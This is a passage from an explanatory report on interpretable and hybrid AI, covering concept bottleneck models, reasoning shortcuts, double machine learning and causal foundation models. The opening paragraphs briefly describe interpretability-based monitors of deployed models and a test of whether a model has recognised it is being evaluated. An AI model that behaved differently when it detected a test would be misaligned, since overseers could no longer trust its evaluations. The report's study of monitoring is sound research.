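Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift in December 2026. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve, and that the team will concentrate on safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. The most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. An early example, which Anthropic presented in December 2025, is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about its own activations. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models now rely on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

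By this report's definitions, such a translation is an after-the-fact explanation, and Rudin's objection applies to it. The text comes from another opaque process and can be fluent and wrong. Researchers have become better able to test it since 2018. To check a statement that a model has recognised a test, for example, they can remove the corresponding state and see whether the behaviour changes. This can confirm or refute a particular statement about a network, but it cannot show that the translation has left out nothing important. With a small additive model, a reader can rule out such omissions by reading every curve.

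## Networks that reason through named concepts and rules

A readable model cannot work directly from pixels, so the most direct kind of hybrid system uses a network to turn pixels into named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "red light", and a simpler part to make a decision from those concepts. A person can then see which concepts led to a decision and correct any that are wrong, as premise 3 requires. This depends on each concept representing what its name describes, which training often fails to ensure.

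### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the idea its standard form. One part of the system, g, turns an input x into a score for each concept, and a second part, f, turns those scores into the prediction y:

x → g → concept scores → f → y

An engineer can build a network that reasons through named concepts by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for wrong concept scores during training. The training examples need labels for both the concepts and the answer, but the trained model needs only the input.

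Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, the model graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the second, it identified which of 200 species a photographed bird belonged to, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns separately to predict the answer from the true concepts.
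- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predicted concepts, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets training bend the concepts if that improves the answer.

| | Typical error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong species, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
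| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data. On the birds, it reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The last column shows a test of distribution shift, in which the researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Concept models did better because many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

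The main attraction was that an expert could correct the concepts by hand. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can change that score, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With the birds, a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes. Independently trained models benefited most, because their f had learned from true concepts. In one joint model with a small λ, the corrections made the grades slightly worse, which suggests that its concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. The simulation assumes that the expert never makes a mistake.

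Such a correction is an intervention on a variable inside the model, which Koh and colleagues distinguish from an intervention in the world. If swelling often accompanies arthritis, correcting the model's swelling score can make its arthritis grade more accurate, even though reducing a patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

The part that makes the final decision, f, is also harder to interpret than it looks in the diagram. For the X-rays, f was a small neural network. Replacing it with a simple weighted sum made hand corrections less helpful, and the researchers could not explain why. For the birds, f was a weighted sum with 22,400 weights.

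### Concept layers in current models

Labelling every training example with its concepts is expensive, which for years limited the method to a few data sets. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), networks pretrained on images and their captions, especially CLIP, have removed that limit because they can supply the labels by scoring how well any phrase fits a picture. But Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that such networks can get even basic concepts wrong, which adds noise to the training.

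*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that strict concept layers still often lose accuracy because the listed concepts leave out information that the task needs. Many newer designs therefore add a second channel for the missing information. This recovers accuracy, but the prediction no longer depends on the named concepts alone.

*From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to build concept layers into a language model's core structure. Earlier language models with concept layers mostly classified texts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes how many of them used concepts that another language model had proposed and placed them in a single layer near the output.

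The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with 8 billion connection strengths. To build it, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) sorted hundreds of millions of free-form tags into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained a program to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with those concepts. They put a concept layer just before the model's output. Each possible word's score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that the concepts do not cover. A user can see which concepts raised a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

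Madsen and colleagues also measured how much the layer reduced performance by training families of models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computation. The reduction was small and did not grow with model size. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through them. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

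This is the best evidence yet for premise 4's "acceptable cost" in language models, though leading models are far larger than those tested. The approach makes only the last step readable. The layers that detect concepts are as opaque as those in any other model, and nobody can follow how 33,000 concepts interact over a long answer.

### Adding two handwritten digits

A concept bottleneck model learns the function f from concepts to an answer from data, whereas in a neural-symbolic program a person writes the rules for that step in advance. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) extended a logic programming language so that a network can supply the probabilities of some of its facts. In the standard example, a two-line program takes images of two handwritten digits and returns their sum. One line uses a network to assign each image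 a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and the other defines the answer as the first digit plus the second. The training data contain only pairs of images and their sums, without labels for the individual digits.

Suppose that the images show a 0 and a 1, the label is 1, and the half-trained network gives these probabilities:

| | Reads as 0 | Reads as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.8 | 0.1 |
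| Second image | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The remaining probability goes to larger digits, which cannot be part of a sum of 1. Two combinations give the right sum, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, so the program adds their probabilities:

P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50

Training should raise this number towards 1. The program works out how much each digit probability matters. Raising the probability that the first image is a 0 by 0.01 would raise P by 0.006, because the other factor in that product is 0.6. Raising the probability that it is a 1 by the same amount would add only 0.002. These sensitivities become the error signal for the network, through the chain rule of calculus:

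dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σᵢ (dP/dpᵢ × dpᵢ/dθ)

L is the training error, θ is a connection strength in the network, and the pᵢ are the network's digit probabilities. The middle factor comes from the logic program and the last one from ordinary network training. Since the probabilities for an image must add up to 1, the update makes "0" more likely for the first image and makes "1" and the other digits less likely. Over many pairs labeled only with their sums, the network learns to read individual digits. The same network then works for adding longer numbers without further training.

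Unlike an ordinary network, Manhaeve and colleagues' design, DeepProbLog, always gives a probability of exactly zero to an answer that contradicts the rules, given the concepts. Other designs are less strict. The semantic loss, for example, only penalises violations during training, so the finished network may still break the rules on new inputs. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that explicit knowledge can also reduce the amount of data needed. The drawback is the amount of computation, since two digits have 100 possible readings and ten digits have 10 billion. DeepProbLog rewrites the sum over readings into a compact form, but the calculation remains infeasible in the worst case.

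### Concept scores that carry other information

Neither design guarantees that a unit named "young" responds to youth. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, checked which parts of an image the concept units responded to and found that those parts did not correspond to anything meaningful.

One reason is leakage, in which a concept score carries information unrelated to the concept. To a reader, scores of 0.91 and 0.94 for "young" both mean yes, but f can use the difference in its prediction. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model predicting "male" uses its "young" score to encode the name of a basketball team. This improves the prediction and may leave the "young" score accurate, but it makes the explanation false.

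*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces this to the training objective, which requires each unit to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. The paper proposes also requiring that the true concept be enough to predict the unit's value, a test that a unit that recorded basketball teams would fail.

Researchers have several ways to measure leakage:

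- Compare the model's accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any surplus as leakage.
- Predict the answer from concepts that should be irrelevant to it, once with the true labels and once with the model's scores. If the scores do better, they contain something extra.
- Calculate how much more information a concept score carries about the answer than the true concept does, which is zero when nothing leaks.

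Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of the last kind of measure depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information, and they tested it mainly on artificial data. A low value can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, about 0.1 for two more flexible designs, and 0.002 for ECBM. But ECBM scores so low partly because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

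Leakage undermines correction by hand, because replacing a concept's score with its true value erases whatever else the score contained. This may be what happened in Koh and colleagues' joint model with the small λ. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that when the concept list is incomplete, forcing the prediction through the concepts alone can reduce accuracy substantially. The model still needs the missing information, and a separate, unnamed channel can supply it without mixing it into the score for a concept such as "young".

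### Right answers from wrong concepts

A second problem can occur even when the concept units contain nothing extra and the rules are perfectly correct. Suppose that each input shows two handwritten bits and the only rule is that the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Now take a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True bits | Network's reading | True label | Label from the reading |
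|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every label is correct even though every reading is wrong, which Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut. Training compares only the labels, so it does not favor the correct reading over a wrong one that gives the same labels. As with the two lamps, more data of the same kind would not help.

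Swapping the bits is the only shortcut here if the network reads each image separately. If it reads the pair as a whole, there are 15 shortcuts. The network could read each of the two pairs with label 0 as either of those pairs, and the same is true of the two pairs with label 1. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to get every label right, only one of which reads all the images correctly.

Digit addition avoids the problem if the training data are complete and the network reads each digit separately. The sum of two identical digits then identifies the digit, since two 4s add up to 8 and no other digit doubled gives 8. This doesn't work for exclusive-or, where two 0s and two 1s give the same label. Shortcuts return in digit addition when the data are incomplete. For example, if the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets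 both sums right.

Marconato and colleagues' more worrying example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights always stops when it should, but it wrongly explains some stops by reporting a red light where there is none. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians. The shortcut is harmless if the rules stay the same and people want only correct answers that obey them. But it removes the benefits that a hybrid is supposed to have over an ordinary network, which are explanations that people can trust and parts that engineers can reuse.

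### How often it happens

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues tested five kinds of system on three tasks with known shortcuts. In the first, systems add digits after training only on some pairs of even digits and some pairs of odd ones. In the second, they judge whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. The third is driving in computer-generated street scenes. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed and false detections.

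| | Digits: answer | Digits: concepts | Shapes: answer | Shapes: concepts | Driving: answer | Driving: concepts | Driving: answer under new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
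| Network using CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Logic Tensor Networks are another neural-symbolic design, in which statements can be partly true. DeepProbLog got most of the sums right but misclassified nearly every digit. Its concepts were no better than those the researchers extracted afterwards from ordinary networks, a process that itself adds errors. The concept bottleneck model did better on concepts because it was the only model given examples with concept labels, between 20 and about 700 depending on the task.

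The last column shows the results after Bortolotti and colleagues switched to the ambulance's rules. DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, although a system with correct concepts and replaceable rules should excel at this task. The CLIP-based network, which has no explicit rules, dropped least and scored highest. This weakens the case for premise 4, but the evidence comes from one artificial task and systems from 2024.

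These tasks were chosen because they have shortcuts, so the scores don't measure how common the problem is elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues think it is hard to estimate how often it occurs in real applications. Before training, engineers can use Bortolotti and colleagues' program, countrss, to count a task's possible shortcuts. For the exclusive-or of three bits, it finds 24 when the training data contain every combination and 192 when they contain a single example. However, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

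### Remedies and what they cost

The surest remedy is to label the concepts. In the exclusive-or task, if the network reads each bit separately, one image labelled "0" would rule out the swap. But a network that reads a whole scene at once can learn the labelled combinations of concepts correctly and still misread the others. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

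Several recent methods aim to work with few labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) has the network compare each image with a few labelled examples of every concept, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image per digit. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (2026) labelled 1% to 15% of the concepts in artificial scenes of simple objects, and its separate rule-based reasoners came close to the accuracy of systems trained as a whole. Comparison with examples works when instances of a concept look alike to the network, as handwritten 4s do, but pedestrians in traffic vary more.

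Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that share concepts, but this requires extra labels for each task, and the choice of tasks matters. If the network that saw only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 must also say whether the first digit is larger, it can no longer use the misreading described above. But it can still get both tasks right by reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Marconato and colleagues recommend the product as the second task and state that only the correct reading then fits. This is not quite right for their two examples, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. An example with two identical digits would remove the ambiguity.

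Methods that need no extra labels take less work but are less reliable. Training the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts stops it from merging 3s and 5s into one concept, but not from swapping them. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports that this method, and another that pushes the network to use all its concepts, fail on harder tasks. Reading each object separately helps a great deal, as the drop from 15 shortcuts to one shows, but in a street scene the system first has to find the objects.

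When shortcuts remain, a system can at least give calibrated uncertainty estimates for its concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains a group of networks to predict the labels correctly while differing as much as possible in the concepts they assign. If one network classifies pedestrians as red lights and another does the reverse, their averaged prediction has low confidence for both concepts but still has high confidence for green lights. This shows users which concepts to distrust and engineers which to label first. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, so training takes several times as much computation as it does for a single network.

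A single network often can't express uncertainty between combinations of concepts, because most designs give each concept its own independent probability. In the exclusive-or task, a network that is unsure how to read an image of 1 and 0 should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. Independent probabilities of 0.5 for each bit instead give all four combinations a probability of 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which produce the wrong label.

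### Causal graphs among the concepts

In a basic concept bottleneck model, every concept feeds directly into the answer. Some newer designs place a causal graph among the concepts, so that "smoking" can influence "lung damage", which in turn influences the diagnosis. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues proposed Causal Concept Graph Models in 2024 to remedy what they call causal opacity. With such a graph, a person who corrects one concept can also see the effect on the concepts downstream. This structure may also reduce leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* presents a method that lets designers specify which concepts may influence one another and which may influence the answer, and reports that this reduces leakage.

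A model can have these benefits even if the arrows in its graph are false. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes two properties that are often both called "causal". A model is causally transparent if a user can understand the causal structure of its decision-making, and causally reliable if that structure matches the world. In one of the paper's examples, a model's graph links two concepts that are independent in reality. The graph correctly shows that the model computes one concept from the other, but it misrepresents how the concepts are related in the world.

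The usual evidence for concept models therefore does little to show that the graph is causally correct. A model can be accurate even if its graph is wrong. Successful hand corrections show that the model uses its concepts as drawn, but they can work even when an arrow points the wrong way, as in the swelling example. As with any causal graph, the evidence has to come from experiments or defensible assumptions. Even a correct graph is useless if its nodes are mislabelled. If the unit called "red light" responds to pedestrians, an arrow from it to "stop" doesn't describe the effect of red lights.

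## Networks placed inside a causal model

A second family of hybrid systems starts from a causal graph and uses networks only to fit functions too complicated to specify by hand. The graph determines which effects can be estimated from the data and which variables to adjust for. This directly addresses premise 1, because the graph supplies the causal information that prediction alone lacks.

### Double machine learning

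The adjustment formula compares treated and untreated cases within groups of similar cases. This is easy with two levels of severity, but if a hospital records fifty measurements per patient, almost every patient is in a group of one. Double machine learning, the method that came so close to the true effect in Fokoué's simulation, uses predictions in place of groups. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, explain it with this model:

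Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Y is the outcome, D is the treatment, and θ is the effect of one more unit of treatment on the outcome. X stands for the observed confounders, which influence the outcome through g and the treatment through m. Both functions can have almost any shape. U and V are noise terms. U has mean zero given X and D, and V has mean zero given X.

Training a network to estimate g, subtracting its output from Y, and regressing what is left on D gives a biased estimate of the treatment effect. Regularisation, which constrains a network to keep it from fitting noise, leaves systematic errors in the estimate of g. Since D also depends on X, some of these errors end up in the estimated treatment effect.

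Double machine learning removes the influence of X from the treatment as well. Averaging the first equation over all cases with the same X gives E[Y | X] = θm(X) + g(X). Subtracting this from the first equation eliminates g:

Y − E[Y | X] = θ(D − m(X)) + U

This leads to a three-step method:

1. Train one network to predict Y from X, and subtract its predictions from Y to get the residual Ỹ.
2. Train another network to predict D from X, and subtract its predictions from D to get the residual D̃.
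3. Regress Ỹ on D̃, which gives the estimate θ̂ = Σ D̃Ỹ / Σ D̃².

The residual D̃ is the part of the treatment that X does not explain, such as differences in dose between patients with the same measurements.

Now suppose that the first network's predictions are too high by a(X) and the second's by b(X). The residuals become Ỹ = θV + U − a and D̃ = V − b. When we multiply them and take averages, most terms vanish because the noise is unrelated to X:

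E[D̃Ỹ] = θE[V²] + E[ab]

E[D̃²] = E[V²] + E[b²]

The error in θ̂ therefore depends only on the products ab and b². Suppose θ is 0.5, V has variance 1, and both networks are typically off by 0.1 in the same direction. The estimate is then 0.51 / 1.01, or about 0.505. In the obvious approach, an error of 0.1 in g can move the estimate to 0.45, which is ten times as far from the true value.

This matters because the error of a flexible network usually shrinks more slowly than the random error in a simple average, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, two network errors of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, which is about the size of the random error. If both network errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product eventually becomes negligible compared with the random error, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased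 Machine Learning* (2025) notes that theorists can guarantee only such slow rates for many promising methods.

The terms in the derivation vanish only if a network's error on a case is unrelated to the noise in that case. A network that has trained on a case may have memorised some of that case's noise. Researchers therefore train the networks on one half of the data, calculate the residuals on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a contrived estimate of g that is almost perfect but includes a tiny share of the noise in each training case. Using this estimate makes θ̂ clearly biased, and splitting the data removes the bias.

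Splitting the sample does not remove the bias from an unmeasured confounder. Suppose that a hidden variable W, with variance 1 and unrelated to X, raises both the treatment and the outcome by one unit for each unit of W, and that V still has variance 1. The residual D̃ is now W + V, and the estimate converges to θ + 1/(1 + 1). If the true effect is 0.5, the estimate converges to 1.0, and more data only narrows the confidence interval around that wrong value.

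Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. In the hospital example, adjusting for severity is a mistake if the treatment affected severity. Adjusting for a variable that both the treatment and the outcome affect also creates bias, so researchers need the causal graph to choose which variables to include in X.

### Temperature and the carbon that ecosystems release

Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning*, applied the method to a model from ecology. Plants, animals and microbes release carbon dioxide by respiration, and they release more when it is warm. A common equation for the total is:

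R = R_b(X) × Q₁₀^((T − 15)/10)

T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius. R_b is the base respiration, which depends on conditions X such as the season. If Q₁₀ is 1.5, respiration rises by 50% for every 10 degrees of warming. Taking logarithms turns the equation into the model above, with θ = log Q₁₀.

Researchers usually fit such a hybrid end to end, training a network for R_b and adjusting Q₁₀ at the same time to reduce a single error. This can fail to identify Q₁₀ if the network also receives the temperature. For example, a Q₁₀ of 3 with a base respiration that halves every 10 degrees predicts the same totals as a Q₁₀ of 1.5 with a base respiration that doesn't depend on temperature. Earth scientists use the term equifinality when different mechanisms fit the data equally well.

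In simulated data with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5, end-to-end training with temperature as an input gave average estimates between 2.1 and 2.3, and they varied almost as widely with large samples as with small ones. Without that input, estimates from both methods approached 1.5, but double machine learning needed less data. Regularising the networks by randomly dropping connections during training made the end-to-end estimates much too high with small samples, but double machine learning stayed accurate.

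They then used night-time measurements from a tower in Neustift, Austria. Double machine learning gave a Q₁₀ of about 1.41, which matches an earlier estimate of 1.41 ± 0.1 that also adjusted for the seasons. End-to-end training gave about 1.3 without temperature as an input and 2.8 with it.

The worst failures in this comparison came from trying to estimate something the data could not determine. Assuming that base respiration does not depend directly on temperature fixed them, and end-to-end training also worked reasonably well under that assumption. Double machine learning itself contributed a smaller gain in efficiency and robustness. On a second task, separating the carbon that plants absorb from the carbon that ecosystems release at 36 sites, double machine learning showed no clear advantage over an earlier neural network. There were no true values to compare with, and its respiration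 estimates agreed less closely with the standard methods than the network's did.

Later work confirms that the problem is general. *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (2025) uses the same respiration equation and calls the task "somewhat ill-posed" for the same reason. It favours simple functions for R_b that depend on few inputs, which can recover the right function if that function is also simple. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) points out that double machine learning suits only certain kinds of equation. If a network can freely transform a scientific model's output, it can fit the data whatever values the scientific quantities have. Takeishi's method looks for network settings where small changes hardly affect the error, on the theory that a network will not need precise tuning if the scientific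 model leaves it little to fit. The method has no general guarantee of finding the right values.

Hybrid models of the water and carbon cycles still had this problem in November 2026. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) describes a model trained on the total water that land returns to the air. Some of this water passes through plants, some evaporates from the soil, and some evaporates from wet leaves. Different divisions among the three produce the same total, so a good fit is little evidence of which division is right.

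### Counterfactuals from deep structural causal models

Double machine learning estimates one effect. A deep structural causal model uses a network for each equation in a structural causal model, so that it can also answer counterfactual questions about particular cases. Suppose that a patient's recovery time in days is 10 − 3 × dose + U, where U stands for everything else about the patient. Someone who received a dose of 1 recovered in 9 days. To work out how long recovery would have taken with a dose of 2:

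1. **Infer the noise.** The equation gives 9 = 10 − 3 + U, so U is 2. This patient heals two days more slowly than average.
2. **Change the variable.** Set the dose to 2.
3. **Recompute.** Keeping U at 2, the recovery time is 10 − 6 + 2 = 6 days.

An average patient with a dose of 2 would recover in 4 days. The counterfactual answer differs because it keeps the information about this patient from the first step.

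The first step, recovering the noise, is simple algebra when each patient has one number. It is harder with an image, because the noise has to capture everything the named causes do not explain, such as the shape of a person's skull. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) uses networks that can run backwards from an outcome to its noise, some exactly and others approximately. It applies them to handwritten digits and to brain scans, where the causal graph includes age, sex and the volumes of parts of the brain. Given one person's scan, the model can produce a picture of how the same brain would look at a different age.

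Such a picture can look realistic and still be wrong. A rival model of the patient could add U to the recovery time at a dose of 2 but subtract it at a dose of 1. If U is distributed symmetrically around zero, both models predict the same results for any trial of the two doses. But in the rival model, the patient's recovery time of 9 days means that U is −2, so a dose of 2 would have led to recovery in 2 days instead of 6. Deep structural causal models usually rule out such rivals by assuming a particular form for the equations, and even a perfect randomised trial could not confirm that choice.

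### Readable models inside a causal graph

The equations can also be readable models instead of networks. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, placed readable models inside a causal graph and compared them with opaque ones. The readable models were linear regressions, additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. The study trained each kind of model in two ways, with all variables as inputs or with a separate model for each variable that received only its direct causes.

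The first test used a simulated factory in which larger batches need more workers and more energy, but the number of workers does not affect energy use. After an ordinary test on new batches, the models had to predict how much energy the factory would use if every batch were size 300. The graph-based models passed the effects of this change along the arrows. The all-variable models received the new batch size with every other input unchanged. The table gives the total error as a percentage of total energy use.

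| Model | Ordinary test, all variables | Ordinary test, causal graph | What-if, all variables | What-if, causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.75% | 0.14% | 42.4% | 0.34% |
| Additive model | 0.22% | 0.15% | 10.2% | 0.41% |
| Neural network | 2.0% | 12.6% | 42.3% | 0.60% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 0.68% |
| Boosted trees | 3.4% | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.74% |
| Linear regression | 0.74% | 9.5% | 41.5% | 6.2% |

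Accuracy on the ordinary test gave almost no indication of the what-if errors. Symbolic regression with all variables was off by less than 1% in the ordinary test and by 42% in the what-if test. Its formula was short and readable, but it calculated energy use from productivity and the number of workers. A manager who read it might try to save energy by cutting staff. With the graph, symbolic regression recovered nearly all the terms of the equations that generated the data.

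The second test, on four simulated benchmark data sets, was much less encouraging. The additive model's error in the ordinary test was 24.3% with all variables and 25.0% with the graph. In the what-if test, its error was 112.3% with all variables and 104.7% with the graph. The graph reduced every kind of model's what-if error by at least six percentage points, but all twelve models still did worse than a model that always answered zero, which would have an error of 100%.

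Both tests also gave the models the correct graph. Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that a wrong graph could make the what-if answers in particular worse, but did not test by how much. The study also didn't check whether people understand the resulting formulas and curves. It does show that a correct graph can make a readable model much more useful for decisions, at least in a simple system.

### Networks pretrained on simulated causal systems

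All these methods require an analyst to choose a graph and fit new models for each problem. Causal foundation models move most of that work into training. They use the same idea as TabPFN, the network that learned to fill in tables by practising on artificial ones, but they practise on the effects of interventions:

1. A program draws a random structural causal model.
2. It generates a table of passive observations from the model.
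3. It sets the treatment by hand in the simulation and records the true effect.
4. The network receives only the observations and learns to predict that effect.

After training on a vast number of simulated systems, the network can estimate a causal effect from a table of real data in one pass, with no further training.

In *Black Box Causal Inference*, Bynum, Puli and colleagues (2025) developed an early version for narrower families of systems. They tried it on the LaLonde data, a well-known test case about a job-training programme, where results can be compared with those of a randomised trial. For training, they kept the real participants' characteristics and treatments and simulated only the outcomes. The trained network's estimates were in line with the trial and varied less than those of standard methods, especially on small samples.

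They also split the network's error into four parts. Three come from imprecise simulation, imperfect training and limited data, and more computation or data can reduce them. The fourth is the uncertainty that would remain even with an infinite table, as with the two lamps.

Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, compared three newer general-purpose models with carefully tuned standard methods on two data sets based on LaLonde's. The outcomes were simulated so that the true effects were known. Cresswell also helped to develop one of the three models, CausalPFN. The T-learner in the table trains separate models for treated and untreated people and subtracts one model's predictions from the other's.

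| Method | Error in individual effects (thousands), set 1 | Set 2 | Error in average effect, set 1 | Set 2 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 17% | 24% | 18 s |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 88% | 89% | 115 s |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 94% | 95% | 31 s |
| T-learner | 9.04 | 13.65 | 28% | 4% | 1,803 s |
| Double machine learning | 9.96 | 15.45 | 34% | 29% | 1,808 s |

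CausalPFN was about as good as the best tuned method at estimating individual effects. The other two estimated average effects close to zero, so they missed most of the true effect. The difference in speed depends partly on the test's design, because Stith and colleagues allowed the standard methods 900 seconds of tuning for each component.

The benchmark cannot show whether the models would be right about an actual programme, because its simulated outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics, leaving no hidden confounders. CausalPFN was trained only on systems without hidden confounders and assumes that any table it is given has none. Do-PFN's training included them so that the model could learn to report more uncertainty when an effect is not identifiable. According to Stith and colleagues, nobody has yet published a study of the quality of the simulated systems used to train these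 models, but they cite evidence that some of the models are biased because confounding was weak in their training systems.

Other work from 2026 tries to make the assumptions more flexible. Some models accept partial knowledge of the graph, such as which variables come before others, and perform considerably better with it. Others return a range of possible effects when a single answer is not justified. The finished network is still opaque. Double machine learning requires the analyst to list the confounders, but the user of a causal foundation model can get an estimate without stating any assumptions, which are instead in the code that generated the training data.

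### Where the graph comes from

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from data, but observational data usually rules out some graphs and leaves several possible. Suppose that exercise affects weight and weight affects blood pressure. Exercise and blood pressure are then correlated, but not among people of the same weight. The same pattern would appear if both arrows were reversed, or if weight affected both exercise and blood pressure. The pattern would differ if exercise and blood pressure both affected weight. Choosing among the first three graphs requires an experiment or an assumption about the form of the equations.

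Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested many algorithms in *TabCausal* on 100 simulated scenarios with realistic variable names from ten fields. With only observational data, the best method, GIES, had an F1 score of 0.70 for identifying the arrows in the causal graph. PC, the algorithm that wrongly identified weeks worked as a cause of unemployment, scored 0.65, and some well-known methods scored below 0.3. With data from interventions, GIES rose to 0.88, and Li and colleagues' own pretrained network scored even higher, but two other methods did worse than they had without interventions.

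Simulated tests can also be too easy. In many artificial systems, each variable adds noise to what it receives from its causes, so variables further down the graph vary more. An algorithm can then find the direction of many arrows by comparing variances, but this stops working when the units of measurement change. Li and colleagues included a simple control method for this reason.

Real data rarely come with a known graph, so performance on them is hard to measure. One of the largest tests, *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022), uses genes because biologists can switch them off one at a time. It includes more than 200,000 measurements of single cells after such interventions. Existing algorithms performed poorly with so many variables. Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them, contrary to the usual result in simulations. Together with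 the weak results on Nastl and Hardt's social data, these findings suggest treating a discovered graph as a list of hypotheses to check with experts and experiments, not yet as a dependable substitute for expert knowledge.

### Where the variables come from

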